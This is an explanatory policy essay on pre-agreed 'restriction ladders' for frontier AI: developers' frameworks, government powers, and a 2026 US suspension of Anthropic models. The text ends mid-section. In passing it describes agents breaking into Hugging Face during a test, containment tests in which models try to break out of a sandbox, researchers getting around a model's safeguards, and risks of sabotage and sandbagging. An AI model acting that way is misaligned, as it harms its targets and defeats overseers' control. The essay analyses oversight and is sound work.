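# Pre-agreed restriction ladders for AI: how they are designed and whether they hold under pressure

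## What is a restriction ladder, and why agree on it in advance?

A restriction ladder is a list of restrictions on an AI system, ordered from mild to severe, that a developer or government agrees on in advance. Each restriction takes effect when a specific condition is met. While the signs of danger are small, the developer only monitors the system more closely. As they grow, the developer limits who can use the system, then withdraws it from the public, and finally stops using and training it. The idea matters most for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because nobody knows for sure what the next model will be able to do. All three publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model abilities would worry them and how they would respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls promises of the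 form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" a key part of such frameworks.

### The five parts of a ladder

Each step has five parts. The developer observes something, such as test scores or reports of misuse. A trigger sets which observation calls for the step. The measures are the changes made at that step. A named person or body decides whether the observation meets the trigger and orders the measures. An exit rule sets when the restriction ends.

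The ladder below is invented, numbers included. It deals with a single danger: a general-purpose model that helps people break into computer systems.

| Step | What the developer observes | Trigger | Measures | Who decides | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer monitoring | Scores on a fixed set of hacking exercises | The model solves half of them | Staff repeat the tests weekly; filters check every conversation for misuse | Head of safety | Harder exercises show that the model fails against realistic systems |
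| 2. Limits on tools and users | Outside testers' attempts to get past the filters | Testers obtain working attack code in more than 1 attempt in 100 | Only vetted customers may let the model run code or browse the web | Head of safety, who tells the chief executive within a day | Testers stay below 1 success in 1,000 for 30 days |
| 3. Suspension of release | Incident reports from customers and police | One confirmed break-in in which the model did most of the work | The public loses access; staff go on using the model | Chief executive | An outside assessor confirms the cause and the repair |
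| 4. Halt to internal deployment and training | Logs of the model's behaviour inside the company | The model gets around its own access controls | Staff stop using the model and stop training it | The board; the head of safety alone can order the first 72 hours | The board accepts a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that work can safely resume |

The first step takes some staff time, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. The fourth needs strong evidence because it stops the company's core work.

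Without an exit rule, a pause either continues after the reason for it has gone or ends when somebody loses patience. In the mathematical model of pauses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a useful pause must begin before the danger passes the agreed ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that follows, and end before the developer's rivals catch up.

A restriction ladder differs from a red line, which is a single limit that nobody may cross. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A ladder can have a red line at the top, but it operates mainly through the steps below. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers, records the complaint that a line set too early handicaps useful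 work and one set too late is useless. A ladder eases this problem because when the first step is only closer monitoring, setting it too early does little harm. But ladders are fully open to another complaint from the same interviews, in which one researcher said that the more concrete a line is, the further it drifts from the danger people worry about.

Gradual release differs from a restriction ladder because access widens by default and nothing obliges the company to narrow it again. A company may open a new model to a thousand users, then a million, because it is short of servers or wants to find bugs. Under case-by-case judgement, managers decide what to do about each model individually. Some published policies fall between this and a ladder. Google DeepMind's first framework listed the abilities that would cause concern but left the company to choose its response each time.

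### If-then commitments

The AI version of the idea dates from 2023. That year Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first in September, and OpenAI published a similar one in December. In October, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, urged companies to make "if-then" commitments, meaning specific safety measures they would take if their models showed specific dangerous abilities. These would apply until regulation was ready. The fullest account of the idea is a 2024 primer that Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, using the same "if-then" phrase. He had disclosed in *We're Not Ready*, a post of October 2023, that he was married to Anthropic's president and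 had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In Karnofsky's basic form, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. His primer gives an example involving weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses what he calls a tripwire if its advice would give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of building and releasing such a weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not even keep the model. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests and act when a model comes near the tripwire,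 without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on the conditions for restrictions. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year expects the commitment to produce real protections then, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, expects the commitment to require little more than some tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had already made this point, arguing that such policies could appeal both to supporters of a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry.

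The bargain never satisfied everyone who worried about AI's dangers. *Taking control* (2023) called responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments insufficient, and argued that developers should have to produce positive evidence of safety. That would shift the burden of proof to developers, whose work would wait until they had shown safety, whereas an if-then commitment lets work continue until a test shows danger. Karnofsky's claim holds best for people who trust the tests. Those who think the tests are poor and the danger close have good reason to refuse an if-then commitment, and he conceded in the primer that his framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for them.

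### Why settle it early

One reason to agree in advance is that people who have already debated what to do can act faster in an emergency. Some measures also need equipment that takes years to set up. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a plan in which states gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production and check one another's compliance. A government that waits until it is alarmed to start this work will probably be too late.

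Agreeing in advance also makes restrictions more predictable. A company that knows which protections its next model will need can hire for them now. Anthropic reported that it had sharply expanded its security and misuse teams to prepare for the next level of its policy. Customers can plan for an interruption, and regulators can compare what happened with what the company wrote.

Another reason to agree in advance is that people can still discuss a fair rule, because no company knows whose model will first meet the trigger and no manager knows whose product will be withdrawn. Once a company has a model ready to sell, it has a strong interest in how the rule treats that model.

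All this would justify writing a plan, but a company could write one and still do whatever looked best on the day. The argument for binding the company to its plan comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a promise that is best to make today may not be best to keep tomorrow, even for a well-informed, well-meaning policymaker whose aims have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency.

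Their example is a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds houses there, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government made a sensible choice at every point and still ended up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, which only a law against building would have prevented.

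The mathematics needs just two periods. The government sets policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the public responds with decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ measures how well society does. When period 2 arrives, $x_1$ is history, so a government that is free to choose picks the $\pi_2$ at which

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

A government that could bind itself in period 1 would add one more term to the left-hand side:

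$$\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This term is the effect that tomorrow's policy has on what people do today because they expect it. In the example, it is the effect on whether they build the houses. If today's decisions do not depend on tomorrow's policy, the term is zero and a government loses nothing by deciding on the day. If they do depend on it, and matter to society, the two governments will generally choose differently, and the one that committed in advance does better.

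AI developers can face the same problem as people building on a flood plain. Suppose a government announces that no model with serious hacking ability may go on sale without strong protections, which are slow and expensive to build. If developers expect the government to give way once a model is finished and billions have been spent on it, they have little reason to start on the protections early, and the model will be finished without them. Most of the promise's value therefore comes from the preparation people do because they believe it. The same problem can arise inside a company, between its leaders and the teams that would have to build the protections.

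Some testimony suggests that agreeing in advance works, though perhaps less strongly than the theory requires. Karnofsky, who was working at Anthropic by February 2026, credited the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with improving its defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to break its rules. But he thought the company had acted mostly because it had publicly declared a goal that its leadership supported, not because anyone believed it would otherwise stop. This is one insider's view of one company. If he is right, fear of embarrassment can achieve much of what Kydland and Prescott wanted from a binding rule, at least while the steps are easy to take.

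### The case for discretion

Time inconsistency undermines the old argument, recounted by the economist Stanley Fischer in 1988, that discretion seemed better than rules because a policymaker with a free hand could follow any good rule anyway. But a fixed plan may still be designed for the wrong crisis. The invented ladder above covers only hacking, so none of its triggers would fire if the model turned out to be dangerous because it can manipulate people.

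Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments, made the best AI-specific case against rigid ones in the same 2026 post. He argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if it was made with good foresight, but harder to do the right thing if it wasn't. He suspected that Anthropic's emphasis on preventing theft of its models had drawn effort away from duller security work that mattered as much. He also described how, in May 2025, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk from its models in one area was low, and more than nine months later still had no compelling evidence that it was high. Such uncertainty is a problem for a ladder, which depends on someone being able to tell when a model has reached the next step. Several of the 25 researchers in the interviews shared the general worry about rigid commitments, and five clearly preferred mandatory reporting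 to fixed thresholds.

Kydland and Prescott drew the opposite lesson from ignorance. They wrote that because economists did not understand the business cycle, governments should follow simple rules, such as steady growth in the money supply. Any breach of these rules would be obvious, and the rules would be slow to change except in emergencies. This advice is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, people can roughly agree on what holding steady means in monetary policy, but not in AI, where one camp takes it to mean continuing to train models and the other takes it to mean stopping until somebody proves the next model safe. Second, the upper steps of a ladder are meant for emergencies, so an exception for emergencies would apply to much of the ladder.

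The case for deciding at the time, rather than in advance, is strongest for the triggers, which are the hardest part to foresee, and weaker for the other parts. A company can settle who may order a shutdown, and rehearse one, without knowing what will make it necessary. Karnofsky similarly argued in the Carnegie Endowment primer that many different dangers call for the same protections, so a plan can be useful even when the forecast is wrong. He also suggested escape clauses, which are written conditions under which a developer may set a commitment aside, for instance when a rival without such limits is about to overtake it. Such a clause keeps some flexibility and at least forces the developer to say when it is using it.

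### Followed, improvised or rewritten

Three different things may have happened when a company holds back a model or decides not to, and they are easy to confuse in a headline.

A company that restricts its AI may be following a step in its plan. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy prescribed for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold but acted as a precaution, which is how a plan with a buffer is meant to work.

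A company may also improvise a restriction instead of following its ladder. Suppose the chief executive in the invented ladder suspends release after an alarming newspaper story, even though no break-in has been confirmed and no trigger has been met. The public is just as safe as if the ladder had worked, but the episode is evidence about that chief executive and gives little reason to expect the next one to do the same.

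A developer may also have rewritten its plan before it had to take a difficult step. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' frameworks, compares this with the wording of February 2026, under which Anthropic will delay only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Karnofsky maintains that the new plan is better, but other people had relied on the old one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

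## Which steps have AI developers written down?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect. OpenAI revises its framework less often. In September 2026 it was still applying the April 2025 version, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new one was coming. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from September 2025. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, published its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* in February 2025.

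### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (helping to build better AI). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as one that could create unprecedented pathways. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but management decides.

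Several other risks have no step. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests and self-replication into "research categories", and was still working out how each would cause harm and how to test for it.

The Critical level for cybersecurity is a useful example because OpenAI has since had to use it. Testing starts with automated tests that are cheap enough to run on many versions of a model. High scores lead to slower and more expensive work, such as exercises with experts. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model meets the written definition. No single score decides this. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both its own evaluations and expert assessments when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

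A model meets OpenAI's definition if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This is fairly specific as such definitions go, but OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence has to be.

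OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the measures required at its High level but not at its Critical level. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls, protection against misuse before release and, for cybersecurity, protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls a Critical model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, counted the missing list among the framework's weaknesses and also objected that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment.

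OpenAI's most severe step, a halt to development, is also its least complete, because OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard and the framework doesn't fix how demanding that standard must be. OpenAI set out the required safeguards in its *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, 25 days after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. It was therefore settling the rule with a valuable model waiting, which agreeing in advance is supposed to avoid. A model that reaches Critical can also still be released to customers. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to a small vetted group, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

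OpenAI has since written down further steps outside the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, with no live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, to test the containment. Once employees start using the model for practical work, OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which the model has tools.

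These reviews cover internal deployment more fully than the 2025 framework does, and they apply whether or not the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI is less clear about who decides. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Anthropic: what it plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's early policies were straightforward ladders. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version defined capability levels and the protections each one required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Since February 2026 the company has used a different design. A table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds and, for each, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes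 that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The lowest threshold concerns AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is to keep or improve its existing protections, which include filters at least as robust as a named earlier set, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security against theft.

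A higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred relevant specialists. Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least the same strength to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats. It recommends that the industry go much further, with security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get past its filters.

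The gap between plan and recommendation is wider for the remaining two thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. Under the industry recommendation, developers would make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, probably supported by internal restrictions on what the models can access. Anthropic plans to describe the models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in published Risk Reports. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee it.

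The other threshold is automated research and development, which for now means AI research. It is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that plausibly include automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power needed to get the same result, the threshold would require roughly $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold improvement in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since that need not double the rate of progress.

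Anthropic writes that this kind of acceleration could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Yet its plan for this threshold consists of ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development that other AI systems check for problems, tests of its models' tendencies, better testing of its filters, and Risk Reports. These measures may be useful, but none of them requires anyone to stop using a model. The plan restricts users most firmly at the lowest threshold and relies on monitoring and reporting at the highest, although one would expect a ladder's restrictions to tighten as the thresholds rise.

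Anthropic's policy provides for delay only in an appendix about competitors, and only for models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which is discretion in the sense of the previous section.

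The main requirement for internal deployment is disclosure. Once Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may already be using the model by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment, but the policy sets no test that a model must pass in such a review. Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a thezvi blog post, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

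Some of Anthropic's measures are specific enough that the company could clearly miss them. For example, the plan for better filter testing requires the company's own testers to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of this goal that is limited to chemical and biological weapons and has a deadline of January 2027. It records that the company met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had said beforehand what would count as success.

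The automated-research trigger has been much harder to define. Anthropic changed its wording in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July text excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. The threshold can also be met if Anthropic expects a doubling that it has not yet observed. Anthropic met it this way in November, in a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

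The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI's steps are most developed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that the company still left cyber risks out of its core threat models, but acknowledged the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. A model that was excellent at hacking but unremarkable at weapons design and research could therefore meet none of the misuse thresholds in Anthropic's table.

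On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day waiting period before the company uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. Anyone can tell when the waiting period begins and ends, but it is not a step on a ladder because it applies to every new frontier model, however safe or dangerous the model looks.

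### Google DeepMind and G42

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. These cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Each critical level has an earlier alert threshold, which is a test result suggesting that the model may reach that level before the company next runs the tests.

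When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind staff assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan can pause deployment or further development, but it does not have to. The alert gives the company time to prepare, but the framework leaves most of the preparation to the people writing the plan. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company prepares a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before release. In September 2025 the company extended safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models with critical abilities in AI research.

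G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards, which protect the public from misuse of a model, and four levels of security, which protect the model from theft. Other companies tend to treat the two together. G42 sets a required level of each for every dangerous ability. It must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required deployment level, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required security level.

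This makes sense because the two failures call for different remedies. Keeping a model inside the company solves the problem of weak filters, which matter little without outside users. Weak security is a problem as soon as the model exists, and more training only makes the model a more attractive target. G42's rule is one of the few that connect a particular shortcoming to a particular restriction, although the company is far behind the leading developers and its rule has had less to restrain.

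The table compares the written steps. "Release only" means the step does not directly limit what the company's own staff do with the model.

| Framework and trigger | Measure | Who decides | Internal deployment | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | At large scale, for cybersecurity | None |
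| OpenAI: Critical | Halt to development until OpenAI specifies safeguards, which then apply during development too | As above | Yes | For the halt: OpenAI has specified the safeguards |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, access controls, security against theft | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | Mainly through security | None; Anthropic promises equal or stronger protection over time |
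| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Similar protections for more uses; advice to policymakers | As above | Mainly through security | None |
| Anthropic: sabotage by misaligned AI | Risk Reports | As above | Yes, by disclosure | None |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security research, logging, model testing, Risk Reports; delay in two cases that depend on competitors | As above; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on competitors' risks | Yes | For the delay: Anthropic loses its lead, or matches its competitors' protections |
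| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Response plan, which may include a hold | Governance body | Depends on the plan | Left to the plan |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | Safety case | Governance body | At large scale, for AI research | For a hold: the governance body accepts the safety case |
| G42: deployment ladder | Safeguards at the required level, or restricted deployment | Frontier AI Governance Board | Release only | G42 reaches the level |
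| G42: security ladder | Security at the required level, or a pause in capability development | Frontier AI Governance Board | Yes | G42 reaches the level |

Most entries in the last column allow the company to proceed once protections are in place, but include no conditions for removing those protections later. If a company finds after two years that a filter blocks a lot of legitimate biology and stops very little harm, it has no agreed test for removing the filter. The lack of such a test may be reasonable for weapons, but it gives managers a reason to hesitate before imposing a burdensome measure.

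### What the reviewers found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares twelve companies' policies by grouping passages from them under headings such as capability thresholds, security, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The companies broadly agree on which dangers to watch, above all biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and that more capable models need stronger protection. METR did not score the policies, and it had helped to invent this kind of policy, so its comparison is better evidence of what the policies have in common than of whether their shared design is good.

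Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks more harshly the same month, using 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks.

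The percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a framework can lose marks for omitting something the company does anyway. The 52 percent figure is harder to dismiss because it measures companies against what their competitors had already put in writing. The missing pause thresholds also fit the pattern in the table, where companies describe a dangerous ability at length but are vague about what they would stop doing. However, the scores are for the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

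The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It cautioned that most such risk management remained voluntary and evidence of how well it works in practice was limited. Neither METR's comparison nor SaferAI's scoring provides that evidence, because both examined only documents.

### Abilities trigger steps, and incidents mostly do not

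Every threshold in the table is based on what a model can do, or what its developer expects it to do, rather than on something a model has done. In the invented ladder from the previous section, by contrast, one confirmed break-in was enough to suspend release.

The omission matters because the danger from a model depends on how it behaves as well as what it can do. A very capable hacking model that stays within its instructions may do less harm than a weaker one that ignores them. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to addressing this, since the company's Risk Reports must cover models' tendencies as well as their abilities. However, an actual act of sabotage would not trigger any prescribed restriction. The policy does have a procedure for reports that the company has broken its own rules. If staff substantiate a report, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective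 action" and, where there is a material safety risk, prompt notice to the board. The policy does not specify what that action would be, and the procedure would not apply to a model that did damage while everyone was following the policy.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treated the attack and the evidence about Astra's abilities as two separate developments that both made stronger safeguards urgent. The Critical level in OpenAI's framework covered the evidence about abilities, because it set out what to do about a model with a certain ability. The framework had no level for a model that had already attacked somebody, whatever its ability.

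OpenAI has since come closer to writing an incident step. If its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same document, describes a "Control Room" that can stop output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built this control into the systems that run its models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

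The automatic stop has a trigger that is hard to dispute, and it takes effect without a manager first weighing the downsides. But it applies to models in training, where OpenAI controls the whole environment. A customer or the police may report an attack by a released model days later, with the facts in dispute, and somebody then has to decide how much access to withdraw.

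## Which steps can governments impose, and have they used them?

Most laws on the largest AI models require developers to disclose how they test a model, what safeguards they plan and what has gone wrong. Very few let an official stop a model. Without that power, an official who learns that a released model is dangerous can only ask the company to act, which leaves the decision to the company even though it has the most to lose from acting.

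### Duties to disclose

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the law with similar rules elsewhere. Under SB 53, developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and face civil penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text but takes effect a year later, allows 72 hours for reports and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026, which aims at transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

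Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official order a model off the market. But companies must follow the frameworks they publish, which gives the state some power to enforce restriction ladders. If a company's framework says it will withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, the company breaks the law by releasing the model without them.

This constraint is weak, because the company decides what to promise, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with what it earns from a leading model. The law may even encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance, which Nathan Calvin criticised for containing nothing binding on internal deployment.

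The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 creates no legal duty. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and the president's anger, but no penalty. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

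The European Union has both kinds of rule. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits developers to define tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might go beyond it. Developers must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. The code is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, and those who don't sign must show compliance another way.

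The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

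Article 93 sets a vaguer condition for recalling a model than for requesting that its developer reduce a risk, even though a recall is the harsher measure. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a request for a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A recall would only take the model off the European market, so staff in California could go on using and training it. The Commission is not known to have recalled a model.

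### The June 2026 suspension

The one clear test of a government stopping a released frontier model came in the United States, ten days after the White House had chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It set up a framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as a critic of the later events pointed out in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

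On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

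Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Officials tried a request first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the government had asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company had refused.

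On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

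#### The legal basis

Commerce used export control law, which until then had applied to AI almost entirely through chips. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

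Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries that includes Russia and China. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including allies, and did not specify which military-intelligence use the models served. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

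Even if the models count as controlled technology, Commerce still has to show that using one is an export. Its rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. That fits a foreign employee who handles a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, but a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

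The government can reply that a foreign laboratory could ask a model enough questions to train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that, for ordinary software, Commerce's rules on releases to foreigners exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

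Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for building cyberattack tools. But he also noted that in January the House had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

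#### The stated reason

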